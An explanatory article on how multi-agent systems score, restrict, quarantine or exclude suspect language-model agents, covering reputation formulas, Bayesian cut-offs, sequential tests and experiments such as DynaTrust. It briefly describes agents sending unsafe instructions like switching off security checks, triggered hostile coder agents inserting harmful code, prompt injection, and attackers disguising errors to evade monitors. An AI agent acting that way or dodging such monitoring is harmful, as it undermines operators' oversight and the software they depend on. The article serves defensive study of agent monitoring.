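# Trust scores, graded responses and exclusion of suspect agents in multi-agent systems

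## What does a network decide when it suspects one of its agents?

A multi-agent system is a set of programs that work on a shared task, each choosing its own actions and passing messages to the others. In many current systems, the programs are language-model agents, in which a large language model picks the next step and the surrounding software carries it out by calling tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service. Because the agents act on one another's messages, one bad agent can do damage well beyond its own share of the work. Operators therefore need a procedure for handling suspect agents, meaning agents with some evidence of misbehaviour against them, whether or not they are guilty. The procedure may keep a trust score, a number usually between 0 and 1 that sums up how reliably an agent behaves, and adjust the agent's influence or permissions as the score changes.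 Alternatively, it may reach a yes-or-no verdict and either keep the agent or exclude it, which means cutting it off from all messages, tasks and permissions.

In a hypothetical team of five language-model agents that writes software, a planner divides up the job, two coders write the code, a tester runs it and a reviewer approves the result. Most of the second coder's work is good, but it occasionally sends an unsafe instruction, such as telling the tester to switch off a security check or run a script from an unknown address. The other four agents have to decide how to respond.

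The problem is older than language models. Online markets such as eBay stored everyone's ratings centrally so that strangers could judge each other. Around 2000, engineers began to apply the idea to wireless networks without fixed infrastructure, in which every device has to pass on other devices' packets. *A Survey on Reputation and Trust-Based Systems for Wireless Communication Networks* (Sen, 2010) reviews the resulting designs. Watchdog listened in to check whether a neighbour forwarded a packet. CONFIDANT and CORE turned such observations into reputations and isolated devices with bad ones, while OCEAN used only each device's own observations, which made it immune to false rumours. Research on the security of language-model agents has grown quickly only since 2023, according to *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the work on risks between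 agents as still largely exploratory. Much of it reuses earlier methods. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), for example, builds a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, and takes its reputation formulas from the earlier literature.

### From evidence to reinstatement

The procedure has four stages: evidence, assessment, response and reinstatement. Evidence is anything the network can observe about an agent, such as a message, a tool call, a failed test or a complaint from another member. In assessment, the network uses this evidence to reach a judgement. The response changes what the agent may do or how much its output counts, and reinstatement returns the agent to fuller participation.

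*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reporting the state of agents, works through an example. A monitoring agent detects a suspected prompt injection, which is text that inserts an attacker's instructions into a model's input. It marks the affected agent as "under review" and can attach a confidence, 0.92 in the example. A coordinator compares the alert with alerts from other monitors and with the agent's technical condition, and may also query the agent directly. It then sets the agent to "quarantined", to "sandboxed" (running with reduced permissions) or back to normal. After a quarantine, other components stop sending the agent tasks and take away its turn to speak. The suspect cannot lift the restriction itself; only a component with at least as much authority as the one that imposed it can. Because "under review" already means suspended,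 even an honest agent that the coordinator clears loses working time.

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that containment is difficult unless someone can tell which agent, message and step caused the failure. In the coding team, the tester receives the unsafe instruction from the second coder, but the coder may have copied it from the planner's brief. If so, a network that looks only at the last sender will suspect the wrong agent.

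Sen gives two grounds for reinstating an agent. The network may have misjudged it, or someone may have fixed the cause of the trouble, for instance by repairing a faulty device. Pathrater, an early design and the companion of Watchdog, had no way to reinstate agents.

### Score or verdict, in steps or all at once

Designers choose whether the network assesses a suspect agent with a score or a verdict. They can separately choose whether it responds in steps between full participation and exclusion (a graded response) or all at once. The table applies each combination to the second coder.

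| Assessment | Response | What happens to the second coder |
|---|---|---|
| Score | In steps | Unsafe messages lower its score; it loses the right to change files, and later every permission |
| Score | All at once | It keeps its full place in the team until the score drops below one cut-off, then loses every channel |
| Verdict | In steps | One violation brings a warning, further ones a limit on its messages, a suspension and a ban |
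| Verdict | All at once | One flagged message ends its part in the work |

Some working designs respond in steps as an agent's trust score falls. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, describe a software layer that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps a score for every agent. With the default settings, a new agent loses its write permissions after two anomalies in a row, and a third puts it in a sandbox with no permissions. Other designs can reduce an agent's influence instead. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) describes a team in which each agent's score affects how the system combines the answers, so a discredited agent continues to answer but its answers count for less.

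Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine a score with a single cut-off in *DynaTrust*. They tested it on agents that write and evaluate code, some of which behaved well until a trigger set them off, so their set-up resembles the coding team. An agent keeps its full place in the work until its score falls below 0.3, when the system cuts all its connections and replaces it with a copy that has a clean memory. The score also has a graded effect, because it sets how much an agent's vote counts when a jury of agents judges a doubtful instruction.

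A verdict can also lead to a response in steps, as in the familiar "three strikes" rule. In *AgentCity* (2026), a governance scheme for economies of autonomous agents, an anomaly triggers a freeze, and three freezes within 20 minutes trigger an emergency stop. Freezes classed as false positives no longer count. *AgentLTL* (2026) applies a similar rule to a single agent's tool calls. It blocks any call that breaks a rule and sends the agent an error message. The agent may correct itself, but after a set number of blocked attempts the whole run halts. Johnson has a longer sequence of warning, rate limit, suspension and ban, but his simulation never exercised it, so there is no evidence yet on how it performs.

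Besides their longer sequence, Gosmar and colleagues give an example in which the response is immediate and complete. A single guardrail (a component that screens what agents produce) flags a possible prompt injection in the output of an agent called Summary Writer and moves that agent straight from "normal" to "quarantined", without a coordinator assessing the alert first.

In practice, scores and verdicts are less distinct than they appear in the table. Li and colleagues penalise unsafe acts so heavily that one confirmed case can make an agent's score collapse, which is close to a verdict. *To trust or not to trust* (2025), by contrast, turns yes-or-no flags on messages into a rate, and its system removes an agent once more than 80% of its messages over its last 20 queries are flagged. Patient designs differ from hasty ones largely in how much evidence they collect before acting, and a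 design can be patient whether it uses scores or verdicts.

Claims about these defences are easier to evaluate when the assessment of an agent is kept separate from the response to it. Li and colleagues object that earlier defences judge agents on isolated anomalies and then block them permanently. Assessing agents over a longer history would address the first problem, and giving blocked agents a way back would address the second. If a new system changes both and performs better, readers can't tell from the result alone which change caused the improvement.

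### Five causes that look alike

Even sound evidence that the second coder sent the unsafe instruction does not explain why it did so. Malice, infection, a technical fault, an honest error and mere difference from the other agents can all produce similar evidence, and they call for different treatment.

A malicious agent works against the network on purpose or under an attacker's direction. According to Sen, the network can only detect and isolate such an agent, because incentives will not stop it from trying to do as much damage as it can. He expects a selfish device, such as a radio that drops other devices' packets to save its battery, to start forwarding them again once cooperation benefits it. However, a selfish radio that joins a route and then refuses to forward packets looks exactly like an attacker dropping them.

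Infection means that an honest agent has taken in false or hostile content from another and now passes it on. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-Guard*, criticise earlier safeguards for sorting agents only into benign ones and attackers. They compared a defence that dealt only with attackers against one that also dealt with infected agents. After three rounds of messages, attacks succeeded more often under the narrower defence, by 11% when they worked through poisoned memories and by 30% when they worked through tools. Their system replaces the attackers and corrects what infected agents write. If the second coder's bad instructions come from the planner, excluding the coder removes a useful member from the team and leaves the planner in place.

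Technical faults are probably easy to underrate. Gosmar and colleagues point out that a crashed agent looks just like a slow one, and that an exhausted usage quota can show up as poor answers. Their protocol therefore records an agent's health separately from any restriction placed on it. The same confusion arises in radio networks when packet collisions prevent Watchdog from detecting whether a neighbour forwarded anything. The sensible response is to repair the agent and limit its influence in the meantime. Johnson proposes a quarantine in which the agent's votes count for less and its contributions go into a low-priority queue, but nothing goes on its record unless the quarantine runs out before anyone has fixed the fault. He suggests treating random errors as a sign of malfunction and systematic bias as a sign of hostile intent. That is plausible for clumsy attackers, but one who knows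 the test could scatter its errors to look broken, which makes the time limit on the quarantine important.

An agent can make an honest error even when nothing has malfunctioned. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods fluently and confidently, and Johnson notes that rules about conduct cannot catch this because the agent has followed every procedure correctly. In such cases the network should correct the output and check the agent's later work more closely. Replacing the agent may achieve little, because agents that run on the same underlying model tend to share its mistakes. A fresh copy of the second coder could well write the same unsafe line.

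Finally, an agent may stand out because it knows something the others do not. The clearest evidence comes from federated learning, in which several institutions train one model by sending in updates instead of their raw data. Engineers call a participant "Byzantine" if it may behave in arbitrary ways, including hostile ones, and a common defence is to discard updates that lie far from the rest. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) explains that treating outliers as Byzantine makes sense when all participants hold similar data, but when their data differ, removing outliers can make the model worse. A hospital with unusual patients is an outlier, and excluding it removes the only data on those patients. Even a justified exclusion can lose useful data. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) therefore separates the damage that a large hospital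 does when it turns hostile from the loss of the honest data it would otherwise have supplied.

Sen also points out that the first device to report another's misbehaviour will contradict what everyone else believes. He would give such a report less weight but not punish its sender, since punishment would suppress the warnings that the network most needs. In the coding team, the sender could be the reviewer who alone objects to code that the other four think is fine.

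### False positives, missed attacks and the effect of rarity

Because suspicious behavior can have so many innocent explanations, any detector will make two kinds of mistake. A false positive occurs when the network treats an honest agent, message or task as malicious. A missed attack is a malicious action that the network lets through. Stricter detection usually reduces missed attacks but produces more false positives. The harm from each depends on the job. In a programming team, for example, a false positive may remove a coder for an afternoon, while a missed attack may put a back door into the finished program.

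The share of flagged agents that are actually malicious depends heavily on how common malicious agents are. In a network of 100 agents, 2 of them malicious, a detector that catches 95% of malicious agents and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones will flag, on average, 1.9 malicious agents (0.95 × 2) and 4.9 honest ones (0.05 × 98). About 72% of the flagged agents are then honest, so a rule that excludes every flagged agent would remove roughly five honest agents along with two malicious ones. If 20 of the 100 agents were malicious, the same detector would flag 19 malicious agents and 4 honest ones, and about 17% of the flagged agents would be honest. With only 2 malicious agents, the rate of wrong flags would have to fall from 5% to about 1.9% for half the flags to be right.

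This matters when reading test results, because experimenters tend to include plenty of attacks. Li and colleagues used five ordinary coding tasks for every attack sample. On that mix, the imaginary detector above would look respectable, with about 21% of its flags falling on harmless tasks, even though the detector itself is no better.

The unit of counting matters just as much. Li and colleagues count harmless tasks wrongly flagged, whereas *To trust or not to trust* reports that its removal rule flagged no benign agents in runs without an attack, so the figures are not directly comparable. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of an honest agent's messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag in 20 messages is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A network that excludes agents on the first flag would soon lose most of its honest members. The 80% rule would almost never exclude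 them. It would also leave the second coder in place, since an agent that gives only an occasional unsafe instruction stays far below 80%, and the team would have to catch each bad message individually.

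## How is a trust score computed and turned into a decision?

A network need not choose between excluding an agent on its first flag and waiting until 80% of its messages look bad. It can keep a running estimate of how the agent behaves and update it after every outcome. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula for such an estimate. They designed it for online markets, where they thought most existing reputation formulas were intuitive and ad hoc. If the network knows nothing about an agent beforehand, the agent's score is

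(good outcomes + 1) / (good outcomes + bad outcomes + 2)

If the second coder in the programming team has sent 8 sound messages and 2 unsafe ones, its score is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. The added 1 and 2 give every agent one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad outcome to start with. An agent with a single good message therefore scores 2/3 instead of a perfect 1. The imaginary outcomes matter less as real ones accumulate, so an agent with 80 good and 20 bad outcomes scores 0.79, close to its plain success rate of 0.80.

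The formula follows from probability theory. It assumes that p, the unknown chance that the coder's next message is good, is equally likely at the start to be any value between 0 and 1. After 8 good and 2 bad messages, the plausibility of each value is proportional to p⁸(1 − p)². The resulting curve is a Beta distribution, and its average is the score.

Jøsang and Ismail allow a partner to report an outcome as half good and half bad, which would suit a coder whose function works but lacks tests. They also allow weights, so that a seller's large transactions can count for more than its small ones.

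### How much evidence lies behind a score

An agent with no history and an agent with 50 good and 50 bad outcomes both score 0.5, although the network knows much more about the second. The standard deviation of the Beta distribution captures this difference by measuring how widely the plausible values of p spread around the average. It is about 0.29 for the new agent and 0.05 for the one with the long record. The network would learn a lot about the new agent from a few small test jobs, but almost nothing new about the other.

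Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* keeps this information by replacing the single number with three, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In terms of the Beta score, belief is the number of good outcomes divided by the total number of outcomes plus 2, disbelief is the same fraction for bad outcomes, and uncertainty is the remainder. The stranger has belief 0, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 1, while the agent with the even record has 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Jøsang points out that infinitely many combinations of the three numbers produce the same expected value, so a network that stores only that value loses information.

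This "subjective logic" also uses a fourth number, which Jøsang first called "relative atomicity" and later the base rate. It is the score an agent has before there is any evidence about it. The full score is belief plus base rate times uncertainty. In an example from Jøsang's *Subjective Logic* (2016), a belief of 0.4, an uncertainty of 0.4 and a base rate of 0.9 give 0.76, nearly half of which comes from the base rate. A newcomer's score is entirely the base rate. Sen found that designers of wireless networks treat new devices as trustworthy, untrustworthy or neutral, which correspond to base rates of 1, 0 and 0.5.

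Some systems use the uncertainty to decide whether they need more information. *Explaining Reputation Assessments* (Nunes, Taylor et al., 2020) describes one called TRAVOS, which builds on the Beta score and measures confidence as the share of the distribution that lies within a chosen distance of the average. With a distance of 0.1, confidence is 20% for a stranger and about 96% for the agent with 50 good and 50 bad outcomes. If an agent's own experience gives too little confidence, it asks others for their ratings.

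In *MITRA*, a general model of how trust systems process information, Staab and Muller (2010) argue that a measure of uncertainty should accompany the evidence at every stage up to the decision. They argue that context should too, since people trust a doctor to treat an illness but not to fly an airliner. Likewise, a good record at writing functions is weak evidence that the second coder will handle a payment tool safely. Separate scores for each kind of task address this, but each score is less certain because it rests on less evidence.

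### Forgetting, and counting bad outcomes for more

Old evidence becomes misleading when an attacker takes over an honest agent or an engineer repairs a faulty one. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply the accumulated good and bad totals by a forgetting factor before adding each new outcome. The factor ranges from 0, which keeps only the latest outcome, to 1, which keeps all outcomes at full weight.

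In one of their examples, an agent behaves well 25 times and then badly 25 times. Without forgetting, its score returns to 0.5 only after the 25th bad outcome. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the same formula puts the score below 0.5 after the 7th. Forgetting also limits how high a score can go. At 0.9, the remembered evidence never amounts to more than 10 outcomes, so even a flawless agent's score stays below 11/12, or about 0.92, and a cut-off of 0.95 for sensitive tasks would exclude every agent.

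FIRE, another system that Nunes and colleagues describe, gives ratings less weight as they age, regardless of how many new ones arrive. It then averages the weighted ratings. If an agent does nothing for a month, all its ratings age equally and its average stays the same, so inactivity alone won't clear a bad record.

A network can also count each bad outcome several times, because one unsafe command can do more damage than ten good messages can make up for. If each bad outcome counts five times, the second coder's record of 8 good and 2 bad gives 9/20, or 0.45 instead of 0.75. DynaTrust, which builds on the Beta score, penalises unsafe acts heavily in this way. The weighting makes the score react faster, but it no longer estimates how often the agent behaves well. An honest agent that errs in 5% of its messages would settle at about 0.79 with a weight of 5, and at about 0.49 with a weight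 of 20. Raising the weight therefore requires a lower cut-off, or the network will start to exclude careful agents for ordinary mistakes.

### Scores built from other agents' reports

No agent sees everything, so most networks let members share their experience. If all reporters are honest and have watched different events, the network can add up the good and bad outcomes they report. When a reporter might be dishonest, Jøsang and Ismail discount its report according to the reporter's own record.

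Suppose the planner has never worked with the second coder, and the reviewer reports ten bad outcomes and no good ones. The planner multiplies the report's belief and disbelief by its own belief in the reviewer, and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. If the reviewer has given good advice 8 times and never bad advice, the ten bad outcomes count as four, and the coder's score falls to 0.17. It would have fallen to 0.08 if the planner had seen the outcomes itself. If the reviewer is a stranger, the report leaves the score at 0.5. This protects the coder against slander from newcomers, but it also means that a newcomer's accurate warning has no effect.

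Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, extend the idea to whole file-sharing networks. Each participant, or "peer", rates every other peer by subtracting the number of unsatisfactory downloads from the number of satisfactory ones. It sets negative results to zero and divides the rest by their sum. Each peer's ratings therefore add up to one, which prevents it from inflating its friends' scores with enormous ratings. A peer's global score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each weighted by the rater's global score. Because the global scores depend on one another, the network repeats the calculation until they converge, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers.

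Groups of malicious peers could still rate one another highly and trap trust inside the group. EigenTrust counters this by directing a fixed share of trust in every round to a few peers that the designers trust from the outset. Kamvar and colleagues report that the method substantially reduced unsatisfactory downloads in simulations, even when up to 70% of peers belonged to a malicious group. However, the result depends on the pre-trusted peers staying honest. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011), a paper on a rival method, makes this its main objection. It describes the pre-trusted peers as points of vulnerability and notes that nothing guarantees their continued good behaviour.

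EigenTrust scores are awkward for deciding whom to exclude. They add up to 1 across the network, so the average peer among 1,000 scores 0.001, and a fixed cut-off such as 0.3 makes no sense. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that two peers with equal ratings might both be excellent or both mediocre, and that the rating does not distinguish a stranger from a peer with a bad record. These weaknesses matter a great deal when deciding whether a particular agent is dangerous, but less when a peer only has to pick the best available source for a file.

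EigenTrust also assumes that a peer that provides good files gives honest ratings. TRAVOS avoids this assumption by comparing a witness's earlier reports with what happened afterwards, and discounting witnesses whose reports proved inaccurate.

Even honest reports can mislead if several describe the same event. Staab and Muller call this the problem of correlated evidence. Suppose the second coder has 8 good outcomes and then sends one unsafe command, which the planner, the tester and the reviewer all report. The coder's score is 0.82 if the network counts the command once, but 0.69 if it counts each report separately. To prevent this, each report has to identify the message it concerns, so that the network can recognise duplicates.

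### From a trust score to a probability of malice

An operator deciding whether to exclude the second coder needs to know how likely it is to be malicious. The Beta score estimates only how often the coder's outcomes are good. The operator can compute the probability of malice with Bayes' rule, which combines how common malicious agents are with how much more often they produce the observed evidence than honest agents do.

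Take the network of 100 agents with 2 malicious members, so that the starting probability, or prior, is 2%. An auditor checks messages and flags 40% of those from a malicious agent and 10% of those from an honest one. After one flag, the probability that the sender is malicious is

(0.02 × 0.4) / (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.075, or about 7.5%

Each further flag multiplies the odds that an agent is malicious by four, because malicious agents are flagged four times as often as honest ones. The probability that the agent is malicious is about 25% after two flags in a row, 57% after three and 84% after four. A message that passes the audit divides the odds by 1.5, so cancelling one flag takes between three and four clean messages.

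The table applies the same auditor to three records, treating every flag as a bad outcome and every clean message as a good one.

| Record | Beta score | Standard deviation | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages yet | 0.50 | 0.29 | 2% |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 0.75 | 0.12 | 1.3% |
| 50 good, 50 bad | 0.50 | 0.05 | Over 99.9% |

Two agents with the same score of 0.5 are at opposite ends of the last column. The second coder, despite two flags, is slightly less suspect than a newcomer, because honest agents also get one flag in every ten messages. A trust score therefore can't be used as a probability of malice until someone has calibrated it by checking what share of past agents at each score turned out to be malicious. If audits of 200 agents with scores near 0.75 found 6 attackers, a score of 0.75 would correspond to about a 3% probability of malice in that network. That figure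 would be wrong in a network where attackers were more common or had learned to behave well most of the time.

The rise from 7.5% to 84% under Bayes' rule assumes that the auditor's mistakes are independent. If the auditor instead reacts to an agent's writing style, and so always flags the same 10% of honest agents and the same 40% of malicious ones, four flags carry no more information than one and the probability stays at 7.5%.

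The calculation also assumes there are only two kinds of agent. If another 4 of the 100 agents were faulty and drew flags as often as malicious ones, no number of flags could raise the probability that an agent was malicious above one third, because faulty agents would outnumber malicious ones two to one. Telling the two apart would require a different kind of evidence, such as a technical health check.

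### Where to put the cut-off

Once the network has a probability, the right cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The calculation below illustrates this with standard decision theory and invented values for the harms.

Suppose the network can only keep an agent or exclude it. Let H be the harm from keeping a malicious agent until the next review, and C the loss from going without an honest agent for the same period. If the probability of malice is p, keeping the agent has an expected cost of pH, and excluding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Exclusion is cheaper when

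p > C / (C + H)

If the harm from missing an attacker (H) equals the loss from excluding an honest agent (C), the cut-off is 50%, and an agent that starts at 2% would need three flags in a row to be excluded. If H is 20 times C, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and one flag is enough. More than 92% of the agents excluded on that first flag would be honest. The rule still favors exclusion because missing an attacker does so much more harm, but an operator who finds this outcome absurd probably doesn't believe that H is really 20 times C. If an honest agent can return after an hour instead of never, C is smaller and the network can act on weaker evidence.

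### When a middle step is worth having

A restriction, such as taking away the agent's right to change files, removes a share a of the harm H that a malicious agent would do, but also a share b of the value C that an honest agent would provide. If the agent is malicious with probability p, the expected loss under the restriction is p(1 − a)H + (1 − p)bC.

In this model, a middle step that restricts the agent is worth having only if it removes a larger share of the harm (a) than of the useful work (b). At the old cut-off, keeping and excluding the agent lead to equal losses. Restricting it leads to 1 − a + b times that loss, which is smaller only if a is greater than b. If restriction isn't better there, it isn't better anywhere, because moving away from the cut-off only strengthens the case for keeping the agent or for excluding it, depending on the direction.

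Comparing the restriction with each alternative gives its two limits. The network should restrict the agent when the odds, p/(1 − p), lie between bC/(aH) and (1 − b)C/((1 − a)H). With a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and H = 20C, it should restrict the agent when p is between about 1.8% and 14.9%, and exclude it when p is higher.

| Evidence | Probability of malice | Keep or exclude only | Restriction available |
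|---|---|---|---|
| One clean message | 1.3% | Keep | Keep |
| None yet | 2% | Keep | Restrict |
| One flag | 7.5% | Exclude | Restrict |
| Two flags | 25% | Exclude | Exclude |

With these losses, every newcomer starts with restricted permissions and gets full permissions after one clean message. After one flag, restricting the agent has an expected loss of 0.58C, compared with 0.92C for excluding it and 1.51C for leaving it as it was.

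After two audited messages each, the network that can only keep or exclude agents will have excluded about 19 of the 98 honest ones. The graded network, which can also restrict agents, will have excluded 1 and restricted about 18, so it loses the work of roughly 6 agents instead of 19. Malicious agents also benefit from the graded rule. Under either rule, a malicious agent has a 36% chance of keeping its full place after two messages, but in the graded network it also has a 48% chance of working under restriction, where it can do a fifth of its usual harm.

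Whether a exceeds b depends on the agent's job. A reviewer rarely needs to change files, so taking away that right barely reduces its usefulness and blocks a serious attack. The same restriction would make a coder mostly useless. A message limit can easily fail the test, since it might halve an honest agent's output while leaving an attacker the one message it needs. Designers of graded systems would have to estimate a and b for each step and each role, and having many steps only helps if each one is the least harmful option at some level of suspicion.

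### Waiting for more evidence

The cost calculation assumes that no more evidence will follow each decision, but the next message may make the right choice clear. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test that determines when to stop gathering evidence. It was meant for tasks such as inspecting goods, where every extra observation costs something.

The test starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after each observation. With the same auditor as before, a flag multiplies the ratio by 4 and a clean message multiplies it by 2/3. The operator chooses two acceptable error rates, for instance a 1% chance of classifying an honest agent as malicious and a 5% chance of classifying a malicious agent as honest. These rates set an upper limit of 0.95/0.01, or 95, and a lower limit of 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05. The test classifies the agent as malicious if the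 ratio reaches the upper limit and as honest if it reaches the lower limit. Until then, observation continues.

Four flags in a row cross the upper limit, and eight clean messages in a row cross the lower one. Mixed records take longer, but the test needs only about 13 or 14 messages on average because it stops early in clear cases. A test with a fixed number of messages would need 30 to achieve the same error rates.

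The limits don't depend on how rare malicious agents are, so in the network of 100, roughly a third of the agents that the test flags as malicious would still be honest. An operator who thinks missing an attacker is 20 times worse than wrongly excluding an honest agent should set the limits to allow many more false positives than that.

A decision to keep observing an agent leaves open what the agent may do in the meantime. If it keeps all its permissions, each additional message is another opportunity for an attack, which pushes the operator to decide early. Restricting the agent makes waiting less risky. Excluding it ends the supply of evidence, because an agent that does nothing gives the operator no new evidence for or against it. Graded responses therefore have the further advantage of letting the operator keep collecting evidence, which the simple comparison of losses leaves out, provided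 that a restricted agent still does enough real work to reveal how it behaves.

### The best moment to recover a compromised machine

Wald's test assumes that an agent is either malicious or honest throughout, but an attacker can take control of a machine that was previously healthy. Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, study this case for a web service that runs on several machines (nodes) so that it keeps working if a few fail. After every time step, a controller on each node uses alerts from an intrusion detector and Bayes' rule to update the estimated probability that the node is compromised, taking into account that an attack may have succeeded since the last step. The controller then either waits or recovers the node by replacing its software with a fresh copy.

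Waiting carries no penalty if the node is healthy and a penalty of η if it is compromised, while recovery always carries a penalty of 1. Hammar and Stadler prove that an optimal policy is to recover the node whenever the controller's belief that it is compromised reaches a cut-off, and to wait otherwise. The proof requires, among other things, that attacks and crashes are possible but not too frequent, and that higher alert counts point more strongly to an intrusion. They expect these conditions to hold generally in practice, although the alert condition may fail for some intrusions. In that case, a cut-off can still perform nearly as well as the best policy, but this is not guaranteed.

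They express the cut-off as (1 − W)/η, where W is the future cost the network avoids by recovering the node now instead of waiting. If the future did not matter, W would be 0 and the cut-off would be 1/η, which is 5% when η = 20. This differs slightly from the 4.8% of the simpler calculation because a recovery here costs the same whether or not the node was compromised. An intrusion usually persists until someone removes it, so W is normally positive and the controller should act on weaker evidence than a one-off comparison of costs would suggest. When the network also recovers every node on a fixed schedule, the cut-off rises as the scheduled date approaches, because the node will soon be recovered anyway.

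Hammar and Stadler tested their system, TOLERANCE, on a cluster of 13 servers against ten types of intrusion. They compared it with schedules that recover each node at regular intervals. In tests that started with three nodes and required each node to be recovered at least every 15 one-minute steps, TOLERANCE began recovering a compromised node after 1.4 steps on average, compared with 6.1 for the fixed schedule. The service was available 99% of the time instead of 97%. TOLERANCE was faster partly because it recovered nodes more often, in 9% of time steps rather than 6.5%. With nine nodes, the difference in availability narrowed to 100% versus 99%.

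The experiment supports using a continuous belief, rather than a fixed schedule, to decide when to recover a node. It didn't test a method that recovers a node on a yes-or-no alert, so it can't show how much the belief itself contributes. The theorem isn't evidence against graded responses, because the controller has only two actions. Hammar and Stadler mention rate limits and access control as possible additions but did not study them. Recovery is also gentler than exclusion, since the node returns to work with clean software. Hammar and Stadler also warn that the method depends on an accurate model of how alerts relate to intrusions, and that an attacker could trigger needless recoveries with a flood of false alerts.

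Hammar and Stadler also assume that intrusions on different nodes are independent, which they justify by running different software on each. This assumption fits teams of language-model agents poorly, because agents that share an underlying model are likely to share its weaknesses. Hammar and Li (2026), in *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout*, drop the assumption and model each failed node as raising the risk for the nodes linked to it. If the basic risk is 2% per step, a node with three failed neighbours that affect it faces a risk of 8%. An alert about the tester would then be a reason to suspect the second coder as well, even if the coder's own record was clean.

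This makes the exact calculation unmanageable, because the network needs a probability for every combination of healthy and faulty nodes, and the number of combinations doubles with each added node. Hammar and Li approximate the answer by having each node's controller simulate a simple policy, such as periodic recovery, and look for improvements on it. Their method worked with up to 70 nodes and outperformed the recovery policies in current use. It also penalizes having too many nodes faulty or under recovery at once. A network that applied a separate cut-off to each agent could respond to a shared alarm by taking down most of its agents simultaneously.

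## Do graded responses reduce false positives?

In the earlier example of 100 agents, the graded network and the network that could only keep or exclude agents each acted against about 19 honest ones, but the graded network's false positives did less harm. A network can make false positives rarer only by collecting more evidence before it acts. A milder response helps indirectly by making it safer to wait for that evidence.

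### How much waiting helps

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of an honest agent's messages and its errors are independent. Under a one-strike rule, which excludes an agent on its first flag, the agent has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of being excluded within 100 messages. Requiring 5 flags within 20 messages makes wrongful exclusion much less likely with the same detector, because random errors seldom cluster so tightly. The chance is about 4 in 100,000 in any given window of 20 messages, and at most 0.3% across all the overlapping windows in 100 messages.

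However, the five-flag rule takes longer to stop real attackers. If the detector flags 80% of harmful messages, an attacker that sends only harmful messages is excluded after an average of 1.25 messages under the one-strike rule and 6.25 under the five-flag rule. The delay is much longer for an attacker that sends only one harmful message in ten. The detector flags about 10% of this attacker's messages, so the one-strike rule excludes it after about ten messages, while the five-flag rule has only a 4% chance of catching it in any given window of 20.

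An honest agent can also be flagged at that rate, for instance if its writing style often triggers the detector. It would then have the same 4% chance of tripping the rule in each window, a thousand times the risk for an agent flagged 2% of the time, and would probably trip it within a few hundred messages. Waiting for several flags filters out random errors, but it can't distinguish an honest agent that the detector repeatedly misclassifies from one that attacks occasionally.

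### DynaTrust against immediate isolation

Li and colleagues compared a slower rule for responding to suspect agents with a quicker one in teams of language-model agents. Their system, DynaTrust, checks every instruction that one agent sends to another. A small language model, the auditor, reads each instruction first and lets through those it is confident are harmless. Doubtful or apparently harmful instructions go to a jury of agents whose roles fit the task and whose trust scores are high enough.

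Each juror estimates the risk on a scale from 0 to 1 and states how confident it is. An estimate above 0.85 counts as a vote to block, and each vote has a weight equal to the juror's trust score times its confidence. The instruction's risk is

(total weight of jurors voting to block) / (total weight of all jurors)

Suppose the reviewer in the coding team has a trust score of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9, the tester has 0.8 and 0.5, and the planner has 0.5 and 1. Multiplying trust by confidence gives them weights of 0.81, 0.40 and 0.50. If only the reviewer votes to block, the risk is 0.81/1.71, or 47%, compared with 33% if all votes counted equally.

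The outcome then changes the sender's score, which is the Beta score with heavier penalties described earlier. Agents start with full trust (1.0) instead of a neutral 0.5, and outcomes count more on sensitive tasks. The system isolates and replaces an agent only when its score falls below 0.3.

In DynaTrust, an honest agent that triggers a false alarm loses one instruction and some of its score, but stays in the team. DynaTrust has no intermediate permission levels, so the experiment mainly tests whether it helps to wait before excluding an agent. It can't show whether removing an agent's permissions one by one would work better.

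Li and colleagues tested the system in four agent frameworks (CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev) with five models from 2025 or earlier (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They used the five-to-one mix of ordinary programming tasks and attacks mentioned earlier. Once triggered, the hostile coder agents inserted harmful instructions or code. The system was compared with a rule that isolated an agent after a single failed check. The averages were as follows.

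| Defence | Attacks blocked | Benign tasks completed | Benign tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | n/a |
| Immediate isolation | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

DynaTrust let through slightly more attacks but wrongly flagged about one seventh as many benign tasks. It also completed nearly as many tasks as the undefended teams. AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction separately, blocked only 48.7% of attacks in the same experiments.

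Immediate isolation lowered the completion rate by 19 percentage points, more than its false positives alone would explain. It wrongly flagged 15.3% of tasks, and losing all of them would have lowered the rate by about 13 points if they would otherwise have succeeded at the usual rate. The extra loss probably came from later tasks that needed an agent the system had already isolated. DynaTrust flagged 2.2% of benign tasks, but its completion rate fell by only half a point, so the teams must have finished some of the flagged tasks anyway.

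The comparison may favor DynaTrust, because Li and colleagues built the rival rule themselves. They also chose DynaTrust's settings through a systematic search, which would give it an advantage if they didn't tune the rival rule the same way.
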